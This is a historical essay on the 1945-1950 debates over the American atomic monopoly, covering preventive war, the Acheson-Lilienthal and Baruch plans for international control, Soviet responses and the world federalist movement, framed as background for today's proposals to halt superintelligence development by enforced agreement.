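# Early atomic-age calls for preventive war and world government, and today's proposals for an enforced halt on superintelligence

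## What the atomic bomb changed in 1945

Between July 1945 and August 1949 the United States was the only country that had atomic bombs. Until about 1950, scientists, philosophers, officers and politicians argued over what to do with that lead. Some wanted an authority above national governments to control atomic materials and plants. Others, including for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war until it accepted such an authority. A few wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union without making any offer first. Since 2023 several writers have proposed a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), with penalties that can include military force. The older debate is relevant to these proposals because its central question was also whether states may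 use force to stop others from building a dangerous technology.

### What one bomb did to a city

At 8.15 a.m. on 6 August 1945 a single American bomb exploded over Hiroshima, which then held about 245,000 people. Hardly anyone had taken shelter, because the all-clear had sounded 45 minutes earlier and residents had stopped worrying about small groups of planes. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946), by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official body that assessed the air war, reports that fire almost completely burned out 4.4 square miles. Between 70,000 and 80,000 people died or disappeared, and about as many were injured. The casualties included over 90 per cent of the city's 200 or so doctors and 1,654 of its 1,780 nurses, and only three of 45 civilian hospitals remained usable. Three days later a second bomb killed 35,000 to 40,000 people at Nagasaki,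 where hills confined the worst of the damage to one valley.

The atomic bomb let one plane do damage that had previously taken a large force of bombers. Conventional bombing had already killed people on a similar scale. The American fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly 84,000 people and destroyed more than three times the area that the Hiroshima bomb did. But that raid took 279 aircraft and 1,667 tons of bombs, and it was exceptional. The average raid on a Japanese city used 173 aircraft and killed 1,850 people. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* estimated, in its chapter comparing weapons, that matching the damage to Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken 210 heavy bombers carrying ten tons each.

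They also recorded a limit that enthusiasts for the weapon tended to overlook. The bomb could evidently devastate a city without stopping the country's war production. Most of Hiroshima's large factories stood on the outskirts, and plants that accounted for nearly three-quarters of the city's industrial output could have resumed normal work within 30 days had the war gone on.

### Why no defence looked adequate

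Air defence could no longer protect cities because an attacker needed far fewer planes to destroy one. If a defence stops nine bombers in ten, 21 of the 210 planes in an ordinary raid get through, and the city suffers about a tenth of Hiroshima's damage. If ten planes carry one atomic bomb each, the same defence lets one through, which can do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb.

An attacker did not need planes either. In June 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, sent the government a memorandum on the politics of the weapon, *The Franck Report*. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) warned that an enemy could hide bombs in every major American city in advance and set them off together. They did not think that a larger American stockpile would help much, because a rival who feared it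 would have more reason to strike suddenly, and they thought atomic war favoured the attacker more than any other kind of warfare. The only physical protection they could find was to scatter people and industry until no 500 square miles of the country was worth a large attack, and they conceded that the difficulties were "staggering".

These were physicists and chemists, not specialists in air defence, but the governments concerned accepted the point quickly. In a November 1945 statement, available from the Truman Library, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that against the new weapons "there can be no adequate military defense". The US government's panel of scientific advisers went further in a letter reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, saying they could not promise that even continued supremacy in atomic weapons would protect the United States from terrible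 destruction. Garisto (2021) recounts in *December 1945* that the scientists who lobbied Washington that winter reduced their case to a slogan: no secret, no defence, world control.

In 1945, however, the lack of a defence against the bomb was a problem for everyone except the Americans. It would become a problem for them too as soon as another country had the bomb, so it was very important to try to estimate when that would happen.

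### How long the monopoly would last

Hardly anyone who knew about the project expected the monopoly to be permanent, but they disagreed about how many years it would last. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Secretary of War Stimson (1945) told Truman in April that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States almost certainly could not hold it indefinitely.

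Franck and colleagues considered several ways the American lead might last and rejected each. Secrecy would fail because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts, and the Russians had understood the implications by 1940. Controlling uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very probably had large deposits. American industry could supply more and better bombs, but for the reasons above these would not bring safety. Franck and colleagues estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, put the time at five years for any industrial country with the right materials, according to an August 1945 newspaper report, *Knowledge of Bomb Can Be Acquired in Five Years*.

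General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it would take much longer. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin collects three different ranges that Groves gave within three months, along with forecasts by several others.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3–4 years to overcome the American head start | 1948–49 |
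| Chadwick | August 1945 | within 5 years | by 1950 |
| Groves | September 1945 | 7–10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5–20 years | 1950–65 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15–20 years if in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

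The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Franck's committee had come closest to predicting when this would happen, and Groves's November 1945 estimate was off by more than a decade.

Gordin points out that, oddly, people with more access to secrets tended to give longer and less accurate estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb. Groves was one of the few who knew that his organisation had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He had also listened to the industrialists who built his plants. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, one of them thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a comparable plant for producing bomb material. In June 1948 Groves was still telling magazine readers that even with complete blueprints, the Soviet Union would have needed at least a decade to build a bomb. He had not accounted for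 Stalin's ability to starve the civilian economy, strip factories out of Eastern Europe and draw on spies inside the Manhattan Project.

The physicists' estimate was more accurate than Groves's, but their reasons were only partly right. According to Gordin, the obstacles Groves named, above all the shortage of uranium and the wrecked state of heavy industry, slowed the Soviet project most. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, notes that the test came twenty months behind the Soviet government's own target.

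Another problem with all these figures is that forecasters seldom specified what it meant to "have" the bomb. It could mean a first test, a stockpile, or a stockpile with aircraft that could reach Chicago. In one abstract, the Air Materiel Command, an American military headquarters in Ohio, estimated that the Soviet Union was eight to fifteen years from having weapons "in quantity" and would not start a war before then. Even after its test, Holloway writes, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until the end of December. For anyone who wanted to use the American monopoly, the date that mattered was when the Soviets could hit back hard, which came well after the first test.

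### Preventive war, pre-emption, threats and world government

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects a later war on worse terms, although no attack is imminent. The Foreign Policy Association's *Reclaiming Preemption* gives a similar definition from the American Defense Department, in which the attacker believes that conflict, "while not imminent, is inevitable", and that delay adds to the risk. Bombing Soviet atomic plants in 1948 to avoid facing Soviet bombs in 1955 would have been preventive war.

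A pre-emptive attack rests on strong evidence that the enemy is about to strike. One example would be bombing Soviet airfields while crews there were loading atomic bombs for a raid on New York. People often swap "pre-emptive" and "preventive", usually to the advantage of whoever wants to attack, because pre-emption sounds like self-defence. The difference was unusually clear during the American monopoly, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs and so there was no Soviet atomic attack to pre-empt.

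A conditional threat of war is a declaration that war will follow unless the other side accepts a stated demand. During the war, Franck and colleagues suggested something close to this: that the United States give Japan an ultimatum to surrender, or at least to evacuate a certain region, before destroying the target. Such a threat is milder than an attack if it works. If the other side refuses, the state that made the threat must either back down or fight a preventive war.

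World government means an authority above all states that makes laws for them, enforces those laws and alone may wage war. Four scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the project's main sites, wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics asking what they thought of the idea. According to Inkstick, the scientists believed that every nation must give up its power to declare war and keep armies. International control is much narrower. It places atomic materials, plants and inspection under a common authority but leaves states otherwise sovereign. This distinction was unclear in late 1945. That November, for example, an Oak Ridge statement called for international control "with teeth in it", above the sovereignty of nations.

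### Four premises, three conclusions

People who would have been appalled to find themselves in one another's company shared four beliefs:

1. The atomic bomb is decisive in war.
2. The American monopoly will end.
3. Sovereign states, left to themselves, eventually fight.
4. A war with atomic bombs on both sides would ruin both.

The end of the monopoly was the safest of these predictions. Even Groves disputed only the date, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a State Department committee's study of international control, assumed that the monopoly would "inevitably disappear". Many people also expected mutual ruin, including some in the military. The abstract from the Air Materiel Command forecast it, and a military paper in the State Department's published records observed that atomic weapons work best against advanced countries with centralised industry, such as the United States.

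It is less clear that the bomb was decisive. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, had predicted that it would be a decisive factor against Japan, which was already losing. That does not mean a few dozen bombs would defeat the Soviet Union, and Holloway finds that in the first five years after the war neither American nor Soviet planners expected the bomb to win a world war by itself.

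The belief that states eventually fight was the most important to the argument, but it had the least support. It generalises from wars that states fought without atomic bombs, though after two world wars in thirty years it must have seemed hardly worth arguing for. The belief in mutual ruin gives a reason to doubt it, because leaders who expect ruin may decline to fight. Supporters of deterrence relied on this reasoning, and meant to prevent an attack by making the threat of severe retaliation credible.

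People who accepted all four beliefs concluded that several states would eventually have the bomb and fight a war that everyone would lose, and that something had to change before then.

One conclusion was that the bomb should be governed by agreement among nations. Franck and colleagues reasoned that the Soviet Union, too, would dread the sudden loss of Moscow and Leningrad, so only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement. Truman and the two prime ministers proposed a United Nations commission that would build confidence in stages. In June 1946 the United States followed with the Baruch Plan, which proposed an international atomic authority whose penalties no state could veto. But the three leaders had already conceded that no safeguards could guarantee against "a nation bent on aggression".

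Those who wanted to threaten the Soviet Union started from that concession. They thought it would refuse if it lost nothing by refusing, and that the United States could impose serious consequences only while its atomic monopoly lasted. Russell's proposals followed this reasoning. Those who wanted to attack saw no use in an ultimatum either, because it would warn a government they did not trust to keep an agreement.

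Behind the call to strike, and behind the willingness to carry out a threat, lay what one may call the better-now-than-later argument: a war that is coming anyway should be fought while it is cheaper to win. Some notation helps to show what it needs. Let C_now be the cost of a war during the monopoly, C_later the cost of a war with bombs on both sides, and p the probability that the later war happens if nobody starts one now. Counting only these costs, attacking is the cheaper course if

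C_now < p × C_later.

If the later war would be ten times as destructive, a probability above one in ten is enough. If the war now would drag on for years and do half as much damage as the later one, p has to exceed one half. The calculation leaves out any moral objection to killing people for what their government might do, and it assumes that a war now would permanently prevent a later one. Even with those problems set aside, it depends on two things nobody knew: whether atomic war was coming anyway, and how much destruction it would have taken to compel or defeat the Soviet Union during the American monopoly.

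### Chronology, July 1945 to September 1950

- 16 July 1945: The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. Groves (1945), in *The Test*, reported success beyond the most optimistic expectations.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- 20 August 1945: Stalin signed the decree that, on Holloway's account, turned the Soviet atomic project into a crash programme.
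- 15 November 1945: Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy.
- March to June 1946: The State Department committee's plan appeared on 16 March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the official title of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The United States presented the Baruch Plan in June, and the negotiations that followed failed.
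- July 1948: During the Berlin crisis Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, though they were not equipped for atomic bombs.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Truman announced the news on 23 September.
- 31 January 1950: Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb.
- April 1950: American officials completed NSC 68, a policy paper which warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise atomic attack within four or five years.
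- 25 June 1950: North Korea invaded the South, an attack that Truman (1950), in *Radio and Television Address to the American People*, called proof that communism would now use armed invasion.
- 25 August 1950: Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, advocated preventive war in a speech in Boston, which set off the public controversy that *What Are We Waiting For* describes.
- 1 September 1950: Truman answered in a national address, whose text the Truman Library holds. "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war," he said, in the words that the Wanganui Chronicle's *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950) carried to readers in New Zealand.

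## The American plan for an international atomic authority

International control was the only one of these early ideas that governments negotiated over. In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed at a conference in Moscow to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the next month without a dissenting vote. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet Union accepted the American demand that the commission work in stages. In exchange, the Western governments agreed that the commission would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The talks later broke down largely over the stages and the veto.

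The United States did not yet have a plan to put before the commission. Secretary of State James Byrnes assigned the task to a committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants. They were David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency; J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos; and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. The consultants worked almost full time for seven weeks, and the government published the result in March 1946 as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

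### Why inspection would not be enough

Most people who thought about the problem in 1945 began with a scheme in which nations would promise not to make bombs, keep their own mines and reactors, and let inspectors check that they kept their word. The five consultants began there too, and *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains why they all gave it up.

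The consultants' first reason was that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps. A country could lawfully mine uranium, refine it and run a reactor that produces plutonium, and would break the treaty only when it diverted the plutonium to weapons. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what the owners of a legal plant intended. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding one plant for separating bomb-grade uranium would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual people as well as meters and accounts. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably of students too. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

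The consultants also expected inspectors to fall behind the science. Inspectors could not recognise a new kind of factory unless they understood the science as well as the people trying to hide the factory, and few good scientists would want a career in policing. The consultants compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined the Prohibition squads.

The third reason was political, and the consultants gave it the most weight. If rival nations own plants that they can convert to making bombs, each will suspect the others of cheating, even with more inspectors, and that suspicion gives each a reason to cheat.

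### Why an authority should own the mines

The consultants proposed barring nations from the dangerous activities themselves, whatever the purpose. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and would alone run the plants that could produce bomb material. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for. Other countries would be warned at the start of the long process of making a bomb, while they still had time to act.

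The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful for bombs only to someone who already has uranium. The plan also depended on rich ores occurring only in special geological conditions, so that the authority would have a limited area to watch. The consultants were too confident about this. Fred Searls, a mining engineer who later joined the American delegation, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources, and Wu notes that prospectors eventually found uranium in places where nobody in 1946 had expected it.

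The authority would also do research, including on weapons, so that it knew at least as much as any cheat and could attract able people. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants to seize too. Nations would keep the safe work, such as running power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants mistakenly believed was unsuitable for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written with the governance of AI in mind, say that such fuel is not technically possible.

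The plan contained no punishments. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory account of the report, enforcement relied on openness and cooperation. Wu writes that the consultants expected a serious violation would probably mean war, but thought it was not their place as technical advisers to say how to start or run one. Acheson called the plan a warning device. If it worked, a country planning a surprise atomic attack would first have to seize plants in full view, and the others would then start arming from roughly the same position. That would have been a real gain, but it fell well short of guaranteeing that nobody would use the bomb.

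### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 Truman appointed Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the commission. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier whom senators trusted, and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once he had put in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report because he feared it would reduce him to a "messenger boy". At the commission's opening session on 14 June, he told the delegates that they were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

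Baruch kept the international authority but reduced what it would own. His delegation consisted largely of bankers, and mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership. He therefore offered the authority "dominion", a deliberately vague word, over uranium in the ground. Governments and companies could keep mining under the authority's supervision, and it would own the uranium they produced. This must have brought back some of the inspection that the consultants had tried to avoid, since a private mine was no longer a violation in itself.

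Baruch's most important addition was punishment. He listed offences, such as possessing an atomic bomb, and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe), which could include atomic attack. No country would be able to veto the punishment in the Security Council. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable. Among the military men Baruch consulted, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz were doubtful and General Spaatz was in favour. Truman approved the idea.

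Baruch argued that a penalty is meaningless if the offender can veto it, which is hard to fault as a point about law. But the United States had itself wanted the veto when governments drafted the United Nations Charter in 1945, because it would not let other countries order American forces into a war. It was now asking the Soviet Union to give up that protection on the question where the Soviets were most likely to be outvoted.

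Removing the veto would probably have made little practical difference. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically worthless, since the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war. Other governments could threaten war, and wage it, without a vote. The voting rule would have settled only whether the United Nations authorised the war. Baruch had lost a good deal of Soviet goodwill over a change that added little to American security.

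### Gromyko's counter-proposal and the vote

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with two resolutions. The first would have banned the production and use of atomic bombs and required countries to destroy those they had within three months. Each country would have punished violators under its own laws. The second would have set up two committees, one to recommend how to exchange scientific information and the other to study how to make countries comply. Gromyko's proposals kept the veto. The political scientist Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought they "really constituted no plan at all", because they set out principles but left the form of control deliberately vague.

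Soviet objections went well beyond the veto. In July Gromyko told a committee that inspection was incompatible with the sovereignty of states, and that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". The Soviet Union eventually agreed to periodic inspections of plants that governments had declared, but its proposals included almost nothing about hidden plants, which were the main worry.

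In December 1946 the commission adopted a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted for it and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Wu's fuller account shows that it took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, which sent its report to the Council on 31 December.) The commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. Bertrand Russell later wanted to back the offer with a threat of war because the Soviet Union had refused it.

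The talks went on for almost three more years. The commission approved a second, more detailed report in September 1947, this time with the Soviet Union voting against it, and in May 1948 its members admitted they had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution to approve the reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. In November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the Assembly agreed to suspend the commission's work.

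### Who would go first

Even two governments that both wanted international control would have had trouble with the order of events. On the American side the order was roughly this:

1. The United States would disclose enough theory for the delegates to understand the problem.
2. Once countries had ratified a treaty, the authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
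3. The authority would build up its own laboratories and take over or build the dangerous plants.
4. When safeguards were working, the United States would give up its bombs. Knowledge of how to make them could also wait until a late stage.

For the Soviet Union the danger lay in the second step, when foreigners would have travelled through a closed country and recorded where its uranium was. A map of its mines and plants could also have been used to choose bombing targets. If the plan had then collapsed, the Soviet government could not have taken that knowledge back, and the United States would still have had all its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have walked away after the early stages having lost very little. They attribute it to Baruch, but Barnard and colleagues had already made control of raw materials the authority's first job and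 assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down at any point in the transition. The government sold their report to the public for 20 cents, so Soviet officials could read this assurance too.

Gromyko's sequence put the risk on the Americans, who would have destroyed their bombs within three months and then negotiated about control. The Soviet Union itself acknowledged that it could not guarantee a second agreement. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser on Acheson's committee, had pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The American loss would have been somewhat easier to reverse than the Soviet one, since the United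 States would still have had its plants and experience, although Gromyko's treaty would have made it illegal to use them to build new bombs.

A little arithmetic shows how much trust either order required. Suppose that the side that moves first gains G if the other side then does its part, and loses L if the other side stops. Let q be the probability that the other side follows through. Moving first is worth it only if

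q × G > (1 − q) × L, which is the same as q > L / (G + L).

If the possible loss is three times the possible gain, the side that moves first has to be more than 75 per cent sure that the other will reciprocate. In 1946, neither the American nor the Soviet government was close to that sure.

The usual remedy is to divide the exchange into small steps, so that neither side can lose much at any one of them. The plan's stages were meant to do this, but the two most important parts of the exchange were hard to divide. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, by Zaidi and Dafoe's count, and would still have had a monopoly if it had scrapped half of them. A survey of half of the Soviet Union would have reassured nobody about the other half. Someone also had to decide when one stage was over and the next could begin. The majority wanted to give that power to the commission, where the Soviet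 Union had only Poland on its side.

Still, the Americans could have offered to stop making new bombs while the authority carried out its survey. This would have been a real sacrifice, but they could have reversed it within a day of the talks failing. Acheson's committee had noted that the plan neither required such a halt at the outset nor ruled it out, but Baruch did not offer one. Wu judged that Baruch's terms contained few, if any, immediate American concessions.

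### Why the negotiation failed

One explanation is that Stalin was going to build a bomb whatever the Americans offered. The Soviet records that Holloway uses give this considerable support. Stalin had ordered the crash programme five months before the commission existed. In December 1945, the month in which the Soviet Union agreed to the commission, he wrote to Molotov and other colleagues recommending "tenacity and steadfastness" in the face of American pressure. In 1946, the year the talks opened, his government set a target of around the end of 1947 for a first test. It seems unlikely that he would have let an international agency own Soviet uranium.

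These records show that Stalin wanted a bomb quickly, but they do not show that he would have refused every possible agreement. A government that merely expected the talks to fail would also have continued its programme, and the United States itself kept making bombs during the talks.

Others blame the American terms, mostly on evidence from American files. Acheson warned one of Baruch's colleagues that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock, who thinks Baruch designed his plan as a propaganda ploy from the start, though they suggest less sinister motives, such as wanting credit for the plan and protecting private business. It is doubtful that even a friendlier plan would have had a chance, which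 weakens the case that American insincerity was the cause. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had no penalties and did not touch the veto, but Gromyko rejected its central idea, international ownership, as firmly as anything Baruch had added.

A third explanation is that the two governments distrusted each other too much for any plan to work. In February and March 1946, while the consultants were writing, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had passed on atomic information, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. That July, Congress banned sharing even industrial atomic information with other countries until it was satisfied that international safeguards were working. These events gave each side reason to doubt that the other was serious. Holloway adds that the bomb made the distrust worse, because Stalin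 feared that any compromise would look weak and invite more pressure. Byrnes had expected the bomb to help him negotiate with the Soviets, but by the end of 1945 he had found that it did not, and he turned to international control.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing any one of them would not have saved the talks. That seems right, although they caution that historians have had much less evidence from the Soviet side. The three explanations are also more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. Distrust made the Americans insist on keeping their bombs until the end, and that insistence gave Stalin one more reason to want his own. It is impossible to say whether he would have slowed his programme in return for an early halt to American production, because nobody made him that offer.

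## World government by consent: the federalist movement

While governments debated who should own the world's uranium, a popular movement in the United States argued that controlling one weapon would not be enough. World federalists wanted a world government, formed by the consent of states and peoples, with limited powers, chiefly over arms and war. The idea is centuries old, but the bomb gave it a much larger following. In July 1945 American peace groups had united behind the United Nations Charter, and the Senate approved it by 89 votes to 2. Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, writes that news of the bomb reopened the groups' old quarrels about two weeks later. Those that had accepted the United Nations as the best available step were confused or dismayed, and the campaigns for world government revived.

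Some supporters of international control of atomic energy saw it as a first step toward world government. In June 1946 Oppenheimer told newspaper readers that the American plan would set up a world government "in the field of atomic energy", as Shevtsov and Daley (2023) recount in *For J. Robert Oppenheimer, a Federal Republic of the World*. The federalists wanted a world government with authority over war in general.

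### Why federalists blamed sovereignty

The movement took its central argument from the writer Emery Reves. In *The Anatomy of Peace*, published a few months before the first atomic test, he argued that wars have a single cause, which is contact between sovereign groups without a law to regulate their relations. Two countries that claim the same province can't settle the matter as two people who claim the same field normally would, by going to court, because no law binds them both and no police will enforce the verdict. Each has to rely on its own strength, and whatever one does to feel safer makes the other less safe. Reves did not think the United Nations would help, because its members kept their sovereignty and the great powers could veto its decisions.

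Cord Meyer applied this reasoning to the United States and the Soviet Union. Meyer had lost an eye as a Marine on Guam, and Time's *In a Drawing Room* reported that at 27 he was president of the largest federalist organisation and was speaking day and night to anyone who would listen. In his book *Peace or Anarchy*, he compared the two countries to two men who have each heard that they are sworn to kill each other. Neither believes it at first, but both take precautions, and each man's precautions convince the other. Meyer blamed both governments for the growing hostility. According to Yoder's *The United World Federalists*, he also thought that preparing for war would damage the United States even if no war came, because a government that puts military goals above economic ones has to keep centralising power.

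Albert Einstein was the movement's most famous supporter. In October 1945 he joined a senator, a Supreme Court justice and the novelist Thomas Mann in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. In the Atlantic Monthly that November he said that atomic energy had only made an existing problem more urgent. "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable," he said, in a passage that Time's *Einstein on Politics* reprinted. He wanted the United States to announce at once that it would give the secret of the bomb to a world government founded by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. He did not want it to give the secret to the Soviet Union or to the United Nations.

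Federalists thought that a world government would succeed where the League of Nations had failed because its laws would apply to individuals. *The Politics of World Federation* (Baratta, 2004), a history sympathetic to the movement, traces this idea to Alexander Hamilton, who argued in the 1780s that the first American union was weak because it made laws for states and had no power over the people in them. If a minister ordered a secret bomb factory in breach of an ordinary treaty, other countries could only punish his whole country, through sanctions or war that would hurt millions of people who had no part in the decision. Under a federal law, a world court could try the minister and the factory manager as criminals. Police and judges would handle enforcement, so it would take far less violence. In theory, this was a real improvement on Baruch's "swift, and sure punishment", which could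 have meant bombing the offender's cities.

But a court can try a minister only if somebody can arrest him, and he has an army. This is why most federalists also wanted countries to give up their armed forces. Einstein wanted member states to pool all their troops, keep only local police, and station soldiers outside their home countries, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done. Law that binds individuals could therefore replace war only after states had disarmed, and they would have to disarm before they had seen the law work. The Soviet and American governments had been unable to agree on who should go first with a few bombs and some uranium mines, and federalism would have required them to solve the same problem for every weapon they had.

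Sovereignty also probably explains less about war than Reves thought. The United States and Canada are both sovereign, and they have been at peace since 1815. The American Civil War broke out under a single federal government with laws that bound individuals. A reviewer in The Spectator (1947) thought that fear and guilt about the bomb had made the public want a scapegoat, and that Reves had given them the nation-state. That is a little unfair, since the lack of a common authority does make wars easier to start. But something else still has to start them, and a world government would have to deal with that too.

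### Security alone, or justice as well

Federalists disagreed about how much power a world government should have. Grenville Clark, a Wall Street lawyer who had advised presidents, thought that countries would agree to give up only the minimum power needed to keep the peace. If the new government proved trustworthy, they could later amend its constitution to give it more. Baratta calls this position minimalism. The main American organisation adopted it and put "With Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War" in its full name.

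Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, a professor of literature at the University of Chicago, thought such a government would be a world police state, protecting whatever arrangements existed when it began, including colonial rule and extreme poverty, and forbidding people to fight against them. Borgese was the leading spirit of a Chicago committee that published a draft world constitution in March 1948, whose preamble made justice a condition of peace. The proposed federation would have had power to tax, issue money, regulate trade and migration, plan economic development, and supervise changes to borders, an approach Baratta calls maximalism.

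Both sides had a good point about the other's plan. A security government would have had to suppress an armed colonial revolt without any power to remove its causes. But the US Senate would very probably not have let a world legislature set American immigration rules in 1948. Einstein leaned towards Clark and wanted an authority restricted to security, though he admitted that experience might show a need for some economic powers, because economic crises can lead to wars.

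Minimal powers were also broader than they sounded. To be sure that no country was secretly rearming, a security government would have needed inspectors with access to factories and the power to arrest the people who ran them. This would have been a considerable nuisance for an open society, and the Soviet government had already told the United Nations that much weaker inspection was incompatible with its sovereignty.

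### Einstein's plan to begin without the Soviet Union

By 1947 the Soviet Union had made clear that it would not join any world government. In *Atomic War or Peace*, a second article for the Atlantic, Einstein (1947) thought Gromyko's stated reasons were pretexts. He suspected that Soviet leaders believed their social system could not survive under a supranational authority, and he thought they might be partly right. He also blamed the United States for refusing to renounce first use of the bomb and for treating fear as the best instrument of diplomacy.

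His proposal was to invite the Soviet Union and, if it declined, to start without it. The Russians, he wrote, tend to resist a thing with all their arts and then accommodate themselves to it once it has happened. He set out conditions meant to keep the new body from looking like an anti-Soviet alliance:

- A country that declined to join would suffer no penalty and could join later.
- The organisation would keep no military secrets.
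- Soviet observers could attend every session at which it drafted laws or decided policy.
- It would hold atomic bombs only to deter an atomic attack, and would never use them first.

Einstein expected Soviet fears to fade as the Soviet government watched a world government at work. He therefore disagreed with Bertrand Russell, who wanted to obtain Soviet consent by threatening war. Einstein was certain that world government would eventually come, either by agreement or through one side's victory in another world war. If it came through war, he thought, the victor would have to maintain it by force forever.

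He admitted he saw "great peril" in the plan. The partial government would have looked to Moscow like American, British and other Western armies pooled with the world's only atomic bombs. Clark warned that a federation without the Soviet Union was as likely to cause a war as to prevent one. The rule against military secrets would have helped, but observers can inspect an army's forces without learning how its commanders intend to use them.

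Einstein did not want countries to have to be democratic to join, because he thought such tests sharpened the quarrel between the two systems. Yet he also required each country's people to elect their representatives by secret ballot, independently of their government, which would have amounted to a revolution in the Soviet Union. Clark and the Harvard lawyer Louis Sohn later dealt with this problem by letting communist parties appoint delegates where elections were impossible, but this somewhat weakened the claim that the world's people would be governing themselves.

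Clarence Streit, who wrote *Union Now*, wanted to unite only the Atlantic democracies because he thought a federation needs shared values. The main federalist organisation rejected this position in its early years. Its first general assembly dissociated itself from anyone who would exclude the Soviet Union or be glad if it stayed out.

### How much support the movement had

In February 1947 five groups with about 18,000 members between them met in North Carolina and merged to form United World Federalists. Meyer became its president. The organization grew quickly over the next two years, and its causes did well whenever they came to a vote. Yoder collects the figures below, except for the number of sponsors of the 1949 resolution, which comes from *JFK, One World or None* (Wofford and Daley, 2014).

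| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Questionnaire to candidates for Congress | 53 of the 65 who replied wanted to turn the United Nations into a world federation with majority rule |
| 1946 | Gallup poll on replacing national armed forces with an international police force | 52% in favour, 24% against, 22% undecided |
| By April 1948 | Roper poll on whether the United States should start turning the United Nations into a federation | 63% in favour |
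| By 1948 | State legislatures that had passed resolutions for world federation | 16 |
| Before November 1948 | Massachusetts referendum | about 9 to 1 in favour |
| November 1948 | Connecticut referendum | 130,548 to 11,467 in favour |
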